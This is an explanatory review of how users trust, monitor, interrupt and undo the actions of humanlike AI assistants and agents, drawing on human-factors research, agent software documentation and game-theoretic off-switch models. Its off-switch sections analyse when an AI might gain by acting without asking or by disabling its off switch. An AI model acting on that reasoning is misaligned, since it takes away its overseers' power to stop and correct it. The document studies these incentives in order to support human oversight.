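# Trust, transparency and user override in humanlike AI assistants and copilots

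## What trust, transparency and override mean for a humanlike assistant

A humanlike assistant is an AI system whose appearance, voice, wording or behavior resembles a person's. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are familiar examples. Most such assistants run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. At first they mostly answered questions, but many now edit users' files, fill in web forms and spend users' money. Researchers who study trust, transparency and override ask whether users can judge how far to believe an assistant, tell what it is doing, and stop it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, asked similar questions about autopilots and chemical plants decades earlier.

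*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that organises a birthday party and pays for the venue from the user's bank account. Suppose the user types the request just before a meeting and the assistant replies, "Leave it with me!" It has no guest list, so it assumes thirty people. It picks a restaurant, pays a deposit that is refundable only until six that evening, and writes back in the tone of a helpful colleague, "All sorted, you're going to love it."

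The user needs to know that the figure of thirty guests was a guess, that money has left the account, and that the refund expires at six. This information is of little use unless the user can act on it by refusing a payment before it goes out, pausing the whole task, correcting the number of guests without starting again, taking over the correspondence, or getting the deposit back. Designers therefore ask that an assistant be interruptible, explainable, and honest about what it knows and does.

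Some people give work to an AI assistant without watching it closely. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding assistant worked in the background. Another checked a few functions of the finished program and carried on without reading the code. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is. It need not be careless, since watching every step would defeat the purpose of delegating, and the interviewees described checking more when the stakes were high and less once an assistant had done well for a while.

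### The terms

The party planner is an agent, an AI system that takes several steps towards a user's goal, acting on files, accounts or websites. A copilot works beside a user who remains responsible for the result, as when a programmer accepts or rejects code that an assistant proposes. The same product can serve as either, with different degrees of autonomy. Autonomy is how much the assistant does between the points where the user takes part.

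Writers use "anthropomorphism" in two senses. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) collects a decade of definitions from robotics and computing. Most of them mean the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, while one describes a humanlike design that encourages the attribution. It helps to reserve the word for the user's attribution, because designers don't control that directly. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) calls the design features anthropomorphic cues, a term that covers names, avatars, typing indicators, emojis and hesitations in speech. A user may attribute many human qualities to a bare text box and none to a smiling face. Cues can also appear without anyone choosing them. According to *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), expressions of empathy or self-awareness can emerge from the training data.

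Trust is the user's belief that the assistant will serve them well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the output, whether they accept, check, change or reject it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the classic account of the difference, sorts rival definitions using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. It treats trust as an attitude based on beliefs and reliance as a behaviour, so trust doesn't always lead to reliance. A user may trust an assistant but have no time to set it up, or distrust it but use it anyway because they lack confidence in their own ability. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) does, but they also use "reliance"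 for the behaviour.

Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine. As Manzini and colleagues report the argument, trusting someone, unlike predicting something from its past performance, involves a belief about their motives and commitments, which is why trust can be betrayed. A machine has no motives, so on this view people can only rely on it, and talk of trusting it is a category error. Manzini and colleagues reply that users may trust the developers through the machine, that many people experience the relationship as trust while knowing it is with a machine, and that AI systems are too unpredictable for "reliance" to describe the case. The third reply is weak, because unpredictability is a reason to rely on a machine less and doesn't give it motives. The second is enough for design, because feeling trust can affect what users do whether or not a machine is a proper object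 of trust. The first adds a complication, because the developer's interests may differ from the user's, and a competent assistant could still steer users to a restaurant that pays its developer a commission.

Transparency means letting the user know what the assistant is, what it knows, and what it has done, is doing and will do. For example, the assistant could explain why it chose this restaurant and warn the user that it guessed the number of guests. Without the warning, the guess may become a silent defect, an error with no visible sign. In a later experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers often missed such defects while feeling confident in their checks.

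Override is the user's power to refuse, pause, stop, redirect, take over or undo. One common form is the approval prompt, in which the assistant asks permission before a single action. Its weakness is approval fatigue, the decline in users' attention as prompts accumulate.

Having an override does not ensure that people will use it in time. Lee and See recount how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew intervening, although they could have overridden the system. To override a system in time, the user has to notice that something is wrong, understand enough to choose the right correction, and make it before the effect becomes permanent, for example before a deposit is lost.

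### Two measures of reliance

Reliance is calibrated when the user accepts output that is right and rejects output that is wrong. There are two ways to fall short, and each has its own ratio:

Overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. User A accepts nearly all of them, User B is more selective, and User C accepts four in five regardless of quality.

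| | Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 78 | 17 | 95% | 85% | 2.5% |
| User B | 76 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| User C | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 20% |

B and C have the same acceptance rate, but B stops four errors in five and C stops one in five. We therefore cannot tell from the rate alone whether a user is exercising judgement or doing no better than chance. A accepts only two more right suggestions than B, but also thirteen more errors.

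A trust rating can mislead even more. A rejected five of a hundred suggestions, so A thinks the assistant was wrong five times. B rejected twenty. If each rates the assistant by the errors they noticed, A will rate it higher because A missed most of its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, also finds that people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them while no objective measure shows that they rely on it appropriately.

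Both ratios are needed, since a user who rejects everything has an overreliance of zero. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes testing people separately on good and bad outputs, as well as a shortcut that only checks whether person and machine together do better than the person alone. The shortcut doesn't measure overreliance, because someone who accepts every suggestion from an excellent assistant will do better than they would alone without exercising any control.

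*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two further measures, based on whether people change their answers after seeing a machine's advice. Participants answer alone, then answer again after seeing the advice. Among cases where the two initially disagreed and one was right, the paper measures how often people switched when the advice was right and how often they kept their own answer when it was right. These measures isolate the influence of the advice better than counting how often people accept it. But they require an initial answer from the user, and people who ask an agent to find a restaurant usually haven't already found one themselves.

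Measuring overreliance and underreliance requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is easy when an experimenter has planted the errors but hard in ordinary use. The ratios also weight every error equally, so B's four missed errors count the same whether all four are misspelt names or one involves the payment.

### Where the requirements come from

Engineers of the early 1980s often saw automation as a way to remove the unreliable human operator. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that it left the operator with whatever the designer could not automate, chiefly watching for faults and taking over when one occurred. People do both badly. Even a highly motivated observer cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Skills fade without practice, so operators are rusty when they have to take over a process that is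 behaving strangely. If they must act at once, they also have minimal information to act on. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of it, but the supervisor of an automatic plant has no such preparation. Making operators keep a log was one traditional way to enforce attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Users can likewise approve an assistant's prompt without noticing what it says.

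Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. These conclusions already contain the demands for honesty about errors and for explainability. Bainbridge based them on studies of industrial operators and did not test the proposed remedies. A trained operator in a control room is also better placed to monitor a system than someone using an assistant to plan a party between meetings.

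In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two opposite failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. They also defined abuse as automating a job without regard for what is left to the people in it. The two ratios above build on misuse and disuse. The finding about false alarms also applies to override, because users who are asked for permission for everything learn that the question seldom matters.

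Lee and See used trust to help explain both failures. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do; overtrust exceeds its capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. People monitor a trusted machine less, so they see fewer of its faults and go on trusting it. In the experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor a system caught almost all of its failures, but people who had other work to do at the same time caught far fewer, and experienced pilots showed the same pattern. Users of an assistant are nearly always in the second group, because they delegated a task in order to do something else. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust" by showing the machine's past performance, revealing its intermediate results in a form people can understand, and carefully evaluating any use of speech that makes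 it a conversational partner, because users may then form false expectations. The guidelines for human-AI interaction that Amershi and colleagues published in 2019 repeat much of this advice.

The warning about speech drew on *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996), which argued that people apply the social rules they use with one another to computers, even when they think it unreasonable to do so. In its best-known experiment, a computer tutored people, who then rated its performance. Those who answered the questions on the same computer rated it higher than those who answered them on a different one, as if to be polite. Reeves and Nass considered this response automatic. They distinguished it from anthropomorphism, which they defined as the mistaken belief that an object is human and thought was rare. If they were right, telling users that an assistant is only software will not stop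 them from treating it as a colleague.

The experiment has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people, whereas the original comparison had ten in each group. The original scores were 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other; in the repetition, both were 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new, though she allows that participants today may assume all computers share their data and so could have been polite to both machines. The original result may also have been partly luck, given the small groups.

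Neither study settles how people treat a chatbot. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) observes that the early experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. Today's assistants, by contrast, can adapt to a user over many conversations. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the social response to appear with chatbots because they are still new and give stronger social cues. That is a reasonable guess, but only experiments with current assistants can test it.

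### What each kind of evidence can answer

Experiments on people can establish whether a voice, an explanation or a stop button changes what users do. They can also measure overreliance directly, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. But the tasks are short and the participants have little at stake. Tests of the assistants themselves show whether a system asks before it pays for something, stops when told to, and truthfully reports what it has done. They involve no users, so they cannot show whether anyone would have noticed a failure. Surveys record what people believe and want. Usage records show how often people approve, interrupt or take over in real work, on a scale no laboratory can match, but they seldom show which accepted outputs were wrong. Incident reports prove that a particular failure can happen outside the laboratory, sometimes in enough detail to identify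 when the user could still have stopped it. They cannot establish how often failures occur, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

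## How an assistant can be interrupted, and when it should ask first

A user can step in before an assistant acts, while it is working, or after it has finished. Programmers' tools offer the widest choice of controls for this, so many of the examples here come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. An assistant that books restaurants would need much the same controls.

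### Before the assistant acts

With plan approval, the assistant looks into a task, writes a plan, and waits for the user to approve it, edit it or send it back. The software has to block changes in the meantime, because a model that is only told to wait may not do so. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to skip all permission checks.

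A plan is of little use if it omits details the user might need to correct. Writing "book a venue for thirty" instead of "book a venue" lets the user correct the number of guests. Plans also go out of date, for instance when the restaurant is full and the assistant picks another with stricter refund terms. Approval may also cover more than the plan. In Claude Code, the choice that approves a plan also sets how closely the user will supervise the work, and one option lets the assistant proceed without routine prompts, so a user who meant only to approve the steps may also have agreed not to be asked about each one.

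An approval prompt comes later, just before a single action. The user sees a short question, such as whether to pay this restaurant $500. The answer may take seconds or days, so in Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the program saves its state while it waits, keeps a list of pending requests and sets a time limit. In the guide's expense claim example, the software reminds the approver after four hours, escalates the request after a day, and gives up after seven days rather than treating silence as consent. The software must also run only the action the user approved, so if the payee or the amount changes after the answer, it has to ask again.

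Approval prompts fail when they show the wrong details or too few details. Cloudflare's sample code lists pending requests with a placeholder amount of zero, so a developer who forgot to replace it could show an approver the wrong amount. Prompts also fail when there are too many, because of approval fatigue.

Permission tiers reduce the number of prompts by sorting actions in advance into those that may always run, those that the assistant must ask about first, and those that may never run. The user sees a setting, which Claude Code displays in a status bar, and the software must check each action against the rules. Claude Code's "deny" rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips prompts. Another mode lets the assistant change or delete files in the working folder without asking. In the current default mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

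Permission tiers are usually weak because a category allows more than it appears to. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, also allows a program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every command. Tiers are safer when they are defined by what an action can do. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that may review invoices but may not release money or change a supplier's bank details.

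### While it is working

A live action log lists each step as the assistant takes it, such as "found a restaurant", "requested the deposit" and "paid the deposit". The software should write the log from what the bank and the booking site return, because the assistant's own account may be wrong. It should also distinguish instructions the assistant has sent from effects someone has confirmed. A log doesn't help a user who is in a meeting and can't watch it. It can also scroll by too fast to read, or hide a payment behind an entry like "contacted the restaurant". According to Gulf News, a quiet dashboard may make users think a problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

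Pausing holds a task so that it can resume, while stopping ends it. Users may interrupt to look at partial results, correct an error or revise the goal, according to *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026). The user sees only a button or key to press. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the programs that run a model's tools, says that once the user presses the button or key, nothing new should start, open questions should close, and the model should later receive an accurate account of what happened.

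If the software checks for a stop only once per step, a tool can start after the user has asked to stop, so the software needs to check before every tool and every new request. If a payment prompt stays open after the stop, a stray click could restart the work. If the model isn't told about the interruption, it cannot determine whether the payment went through and may pay again. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore recommends different messages for work that did not run and work that did not finish. In the paper's test system, a stop command immediately produced a report that a 30-second command had been aborted, but the command ran to completion.

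In a takeover, the user does the next step themselves, such as typing a card number into the browser the assistant was using. The software has to hand over the page in its current state and keep the assistant from clicking or typing at the same time. When control returns, the assistant must read the page again, or it will act on outdated information. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the user takes over with little context, because a half-completed form doesn't show why the assistant chose a particular restaurant or what it has already promised the owner.

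### Why stopping the assistant may not stop the work

*The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that halting a model prevents further output, but other systems may still carry out the instructions it has issued. Suppose the party-planning assistant has queued thirty invitations, delegated the cake to another agent and told the bank to pay the deposit. When the user presses stop, the assistant stops responding, but the invitations may still go out because they are in the mail service's own queue. The other agent may still order the cake because it runs on a different computer and has its instructions. The bank can pay the deposit without further input from the assistant.

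The standards that agents use to exchange work do not guarantee that a cancelled task will stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares two of them. Under A2A, which lets agents pass tasks to one another, a system that receives a cancellation attempts it, "but success is not guaranteed", and there is no command to cancel everything at once. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects assistants to tools, the receiver may ignore a cancellation. This latitude has a purpose, because a program that stops after charging a card but before recording the booking leaves the customer with a charge and no table. But a user who sees the word "cancelled" can't tell whether the work has stopped or a stop has only been requested.

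*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) treats a cancellation as a request, not proof that work has stopped. Software can often discard a task that an agent has only proposed. Once another system accepts the task, it may sit in a queue that outlasts the agent. A task under way may have given other programs credentials that let them act for the user, and a task near completion may finish before the stop command takes effect. Even killing the agent's process doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped, because remote tasks and scheduled triggers may already have the authority to act.

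An assistant's work can continue after the user stops the task. Programmers faced a version of this problem forty years ago, when one computer asked another to run a calculation and the calculation continued after the request had lapsed. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) finds the same kind of leftover work, called "orphans", in today's agent software. One remedy is a gate outside the agent that checks every payment, message or deletion and refuses any that come from a stopped task. The gate would block invitations that had not yet reached the mail service. It could not recall an instruction already sent to a bank, so the user would still have to find out whether the payment was pending or complete, and whether it could be cancelled.

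Stopping only part of a job can cause trouble too. In the system described in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), cancelling a subtask kills its process, but the subtasks that depend on it still run, with a cancellation marker in place of its result. If the party planner worked this way, cancelling the venue search could leave it sending invitations with no address. It would therefore be better for a stop screen to show "stopping" until each part has confirmed that it has stopped, then list what finished, what did not, and what remains unknown.

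### Interrupting by voice

People interrupt a voice assistant by talking over it, which engineers call barge-in. The microphone then picks up both voices. The device has a copy of the sound it is playing, so it can subtract an estimate of that sound from the microphone signal (echo cancellation) and test whether the rest is speech. The test must be quick, but a cough, a television or an encouraging "mm-hm" should not end the assistant's reply.

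Once the device detects an interruption, it has to stop playback. Software usually generates speech faster than the loudspeaker plays it, so several seconds of unheard audio may be waiting. The device has to discard that audio and stop generating more, or the assistant will keep talking over the user.

When a user interrupts a spoken reply, the assistant's record of the conversation needs correcting. Suppose a party-planning assistant's full reply is "I've booked a table for thirty, and you can get the deposit back until six", and the user cuts in after "thirty" to say "No, twelve!" The record contains the whole sentence. Unless the software trims it to the words that were played aloud, the model will continue as if the user had heard about the deadline and may never mention it again, and the user would have no sign that anything was missing. Trimming is approximate because the software has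 to match a moment in the audio to a word in the text and allow for network delays.

Interrupting an assistant's speech doesn't change a booking it has already made. If a user cuts in with "No, twelve!", the assistant stops talking, but it has already paid the deposit for thirty. The assistant has to work out whether an interruption applies to its speech, the task or both. A user who hears it go silent may assume that the task has stopped too.

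### Undoing what has happened

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work. Claude Code saves one at each user request, and the user can open a list of past requests and restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic's documentation, checkpoints cover only changes made with the assistant's file-editing tools, not those made by other commands or, usually, by helper agents. Restoring a checkpoint may therefore return some files to their earlier state and leave others changed.

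Actions are much harder to undo outside the user's computer. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what the assistant has in its context from what it has changed in the world. Software can restore the context at any time, but actions in the world differ in how far they can be undone. Some change nothing, like looking up a menu, and some have an exact inverse, like moving a file. Others can only be compensated for, as when the assistant cancels a booking and the user loses part of the deposit. The rest are irreversible. If the assistant emails the guest list to the wrong person, that person still knows who is on it even after the message is deleted from the sent folder.

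Restoring only the assistant's context can cause harm. If the assistant returns to a checkpoint from before it made a payment, its context no longer includes that payment, and it may pay again. Preventing this requires a separate record of irreversible actions that is not erased when the context is restored.

To be able to reverse a payment later, the software also has to save the booking reference when it pays. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that the ability to undo outside effects is the rarest of the capabilities it examines, partly because developers seldom record the information needed to undo them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each tool declare in advance whether its actions are reversible. It notes that the labels available under MCP do not directly state the reverse action, who may perform it, what it costs or how long it remains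 possible. With that information, an assistant could tell the user before paying that, for example, a booking is refundable until six.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Questions interrupt the user, so an assistant shouldn't ask about everything. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz weighed the benefits of asking against the drawbacks. His example was LookOut, which read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was high.

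Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. We can derive a simple rule by expressing those values in money. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, b the benefit of acting if they do, L the loss from acting if they don't, and c the cost of interrupting them.

| | User wants the action (probability p) | User does not (probability 1 − p) |
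|---|---|---|
| Act at once | b | −L |
| Ask first | b − c | −c |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once is worth pb − (1 − p)L on average. Asking is worth pb − c, because the user approves the action if they want it and refuses it if they don't. The benefit is the same in both expressions and cancels out, so the assistant should ask rather than act when:

(1 − p)L > c

(Asking also has to beat doing nothing, which it does when pb > c.)

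Suppose the party-planning assistant is 99% sure that the user wants to pay a $500 deposit, and the user would lose the whole sum if it is wrong. The assistant estimates the cost of an interruption at 50 cents. The expected loss from acting without asking is 0.01 × $500 = $5, ten times the cost of asking. With these figures, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure.

This assumes a user who catches every mistake. If the user catches only a share r of unwanted actions, asking prevents only that share of the loss, and the rule becomes:

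r(1 − p)L > c

| Share of unwanted actions caught (r) | Loss that asking prevents | Less the 50-cent interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| 13.6% | $0.68 | $0.18 |
| 5% | $0.25 | −$0.25 |

The two lower catch rates come from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. Paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The prompt breaks even at a catch rate of 10%, so at 5% it costs more than it saves, even though the assistant is no more certain and the deposit is no smaller.

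The rule assumes that p is accurate. An assistant that is 99.99% sure when it should be 99% sure will put the expected loss at five cents and pay without asking. LookOut got its probability from a classifier that Horvitz had trained on about a thousand messages for one narrow purpose, whereas a general assistant has to judge requests of every kind. The rule also assumes that people never refuse an action they want. If the deposit secures a party worth $20 to the user, and they mistakenly refuse one wanted payment in a hundred, the refusals cost about 20 cents per prompt, which is more than the 18-cent gain in the middle row.

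This calculation also treats each prompt separately, so it ignores approval fatigue. If a run of trivial questions lowers the user's catch rate from 13.6% to 5%, the question about the deposit loses 43 cents of its value. A designer should count that loss against the trivial questions, since removing them would make the important prompt more effective.

How much an interruption disrupts someone also depends on when it comes. Horvitz found that people wanted LookOut to wait longer before offering help with a long message than with a short one, so he had it set the delay by the message's length. Users could also set the thresholds for asking and acting. When LookOut could not identify the time of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and let the user choose. Horvitz called this a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly. The party planner could similarly hold a table without paying.

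Being able to undo an action lowers L. Suppose that nine times in ten the user notices an unwanted deposit before the six o'clock deadline and gets it back at a cost of $10 in time and trouble. The average loss falls from $500 to 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $500 = $59. Asking a perfect reviewer then prevents 59 cents of expected loss, barely more than the interruption costs, and asking one who catches 13.6% of errors prevents eight cents. The assistant might as well pay the deposit and tell the user how to reverse it. But if the user doesn't hear of the deadline until seven, L is $500 again.

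### The off-switch game

The assistant described so far follows the rule it is given. A program that pursues a goal on its own might have a reason not to ask permission, since a refusal would keep it from reaching the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give such a program a reason to let a person stop it.

In their game, a robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain whether the action is good for her. Suppose it believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

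- Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting for a human who always judges correctly yields 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one.
- Waiting for a human who always says yes yields 1, the same as acting at once.

Deferring to the perfect judge gains 6, the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and strictly gains if it considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. It gains because her choice carries information it lacks. If her answer is unrelated to the value of the action, the gain disappears. A human who decides by tossing a coin reduces the average to 0.5, so the robot would do better to ignore her.

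Real people fall somewhere in between. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives the gain from deferring as:

gain = σ² × (how strongly approval responds to value) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

A robot should defer to a person when it is unsure and her approvals track what is good for her, but not when it is nearly certain and she is erratic. The original paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the result to any pattern of human error.

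The game is a model of incentives, not a forecast of how today's assistants behave, since they do not work by calculating an explicit belief about the user's preferences. It covers a single decision and assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking. It also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were another, the robot might gain by disabling the switch, consulting that source and then deciding for itself. Designers also cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

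Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop it in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant has deletion code and knows which of the two systems it suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

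| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user does best by saying yes only on the new system, which yields (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-system code at once and asks only about new-system code, the yield rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

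The user learns nothing about the code from the assistant's question. If the assistant reported which system the code was for, the user could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Partial communication is less dependable and can even make the best assistant defer less. These results suggest that an approval prompt should include the facts on which the answer depends.

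### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions in which oversight carries a penalty. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent plays, the human cannot override it, even while overseeing, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask. Overman and Bayati exclude this override on purpose, to represent situations where forced intervention is too burdensome or impossible.

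According to one theorem, when the agent gains by acting alone where it used to ask, the human does not lose, provided two conditions hold. First, their incentives must be aligned closely enough that a single shared quantity tracks what either gains by changing its own behaviour. Second, being asked more often must bring the human no separate benefit. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The theorem is then true almost by definition, because anything that helps one helps the other.

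Overman and Bayati prove a weaker result for rewards that differ slightly. If each side's reward differs from the shared one by at most κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. Their first experiment uses γ = 0.99, which makes the limit 400κ, so a small conflict of interest could in principle do considerable harm over a long task. An assistant would have such a conflict if its developer earned a commission from certain restaurants.

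The main test used short decision problems made from 144 scenarios in which assistants use email, payment services and other tools. In one, a user asks an assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The "human" oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

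But that "human" was a second language model, trained alongside the agent on the same reward. It did not get tired or have other work to return to. It also did not have to spot the mistake, because the scenarios guarantee a safe step whenever the agent asks and the overseer oversees. In the asking rule, this makes r equal to 1 by construction. When a real person clicks "yes" without reading the agent's question, the next step may still be unsafe.

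## What design guidelines and laws require

Published guidelines cover how designers can handle many of these problems, and some governments now set legal minimums. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, made eighteen recommendations, grouped into four stages of use.

| Stage | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| At the start | Make clear what it can do, and how well |
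| During use | Time its services to suit what the user is doing; show relevant information; match social norms; avoid reinforcing social biases |
| When it is wrong | Be easy to call up, to dismiss and to correct; do less when unsure of the user's goal; explain why it acted as it did |
| Over time | Remember recent interactions; learn from the user's behaviour; change cautiously; invite specific feedback; show how the user's actions will affect what it does later; offer overall controls; announce changes |

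Under the guideline on correction, designers should make it easy to "edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong". The guideline on doing less follows Horvitz, who also co-wrote the guidelines.

Amershi and colleagues wrote their eighteen guidelines for products that mostly made suggestions, such as navigation apps and music recommenders. A user can dismiss a bad song with one click, but none of the guidelines explains how to stop a task that another company's computer is already carrying out, or how to warn a user that a payment will soon be final. The advice to make clear how well a system works is also harder to follow for a general assistant. A spam filter does one job and has one error rate, but an assistant planning a party may be excellent at finding restaurants and poor at reading their refund terms. An accurate figure for its overall performance would then give the user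 false confidence in what it says about a deposit.

To write the guidelines, Amershi and colleagues collected more than 150 recommendations from companies and researchers, merged them, and asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples in 20 popular products. The practitioners found products that followed the guidelines and others that broke them, so the advice is clear enough to apply and relevant to many kinds of software. The study didn't test whether users catch more errors when a product follows the guidelines.

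### What developers advise

Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, first published in 2019 and since revised, tells designers to "help users calibrate their trust" by explaining when to rely on a system and when to use their own judgement. It also advises handing control back to the user when the system fails. The user must then know the situation, what to do next and how to do it, information that Bainbridge found plant operators lacked. The guidebook draws on the experience of Google's product teams and on published research.

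The September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers agents in more detail than earlier versions. Under this version, an agent should work within an agreed "scope of autonomy" that sets out which smaller goals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The scope should also include a time or condition at which the agent stops unless the user renews it. The party planner might be allowed to contact restaurants and spend up to $500, but not to share the guest list, and would have to stop on Friday. The deadline would help a user who forgot that the assistant was still running. Because a model may not behave as intended, a spending limit is safer if the payment software enforces it too.

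Anthropic's framework for safe and trustworthy agents (2025) says people should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, "particularly before high-stakes decisions are made". For example, if an agent finds that a company is overspending on software subscriptions, the company would probably want a person to approve the changes before the agent cancels anything. The framework also says users should be able to see how an agent is approaching a problem. Otherwise, someone who asked for help keeping customers might be baffled when the agent contacts the facilities team about the office layout.

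The OpenAI and Anthropic documents give examples and reasons, and the reasons are often good, but neither document reports an experiment on users. The advice that an assistant ask before important actions depends on users reading the question, and there is evidence that they often approve without much attention.

### The dispute over humanlike design

Amershi and colleagues advise designers to match the social norms that users expect. For an assistant that talks, this might mean being polite or sounding pleased about a user's party. Researchers disagree about whether sounding pleased helps the user.

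*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case against humanlike design. People know more about other people than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret a machine that resembles a person. They may then trust it or grow attached to it, and as a result reveal private information, let it make their decisions, or turn to it in a crisis that it cannot handle. The paper accepts trust that matches what a system can do, but objects to developers encouraging trust that comes from feeling close to it. When a party-planning assistant says "you're going to love it", the user may feel well looked after, but the remark is no evidence that the assistant read the refund terms.

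Manzini and colleagues add that a friendly manner can make users believe both that an assistant is competent and that it shares their interests. They cite evidence that humanlike behaviour can even make up for poor reliability in users' eyes. They note that people form bonds with systems they know to be machines. If so, an "AI" label will correct a mistake about what the assistant is but may not remove the misplaced trust.

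Much of this evidence comes from robots, older voice assistants and companion apps. People who choose a companion app may be looking for attachment, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how an office worker will treat a spreadsheet assistant. Akbulut and colleagues call the effects of humanlike AI "often benign" and the wider social harms they discuss hypothetical. Their argument is a reason to test humanlike features before adding them, but it doesn't show that every such feature does harm.

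Critics have also tried to identify which humanlike features cause problems. Maeda (2025), in *Misplaced Capabilities*, had chatbots play different roles to draw out and classify their humanlike features, and explored ways to remove them. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, audited six chatbots; one researcher held ten conversations with each. They criticised personal names, warm replies to users who said they were lonely, and text that appears gradually as if someone were typing.

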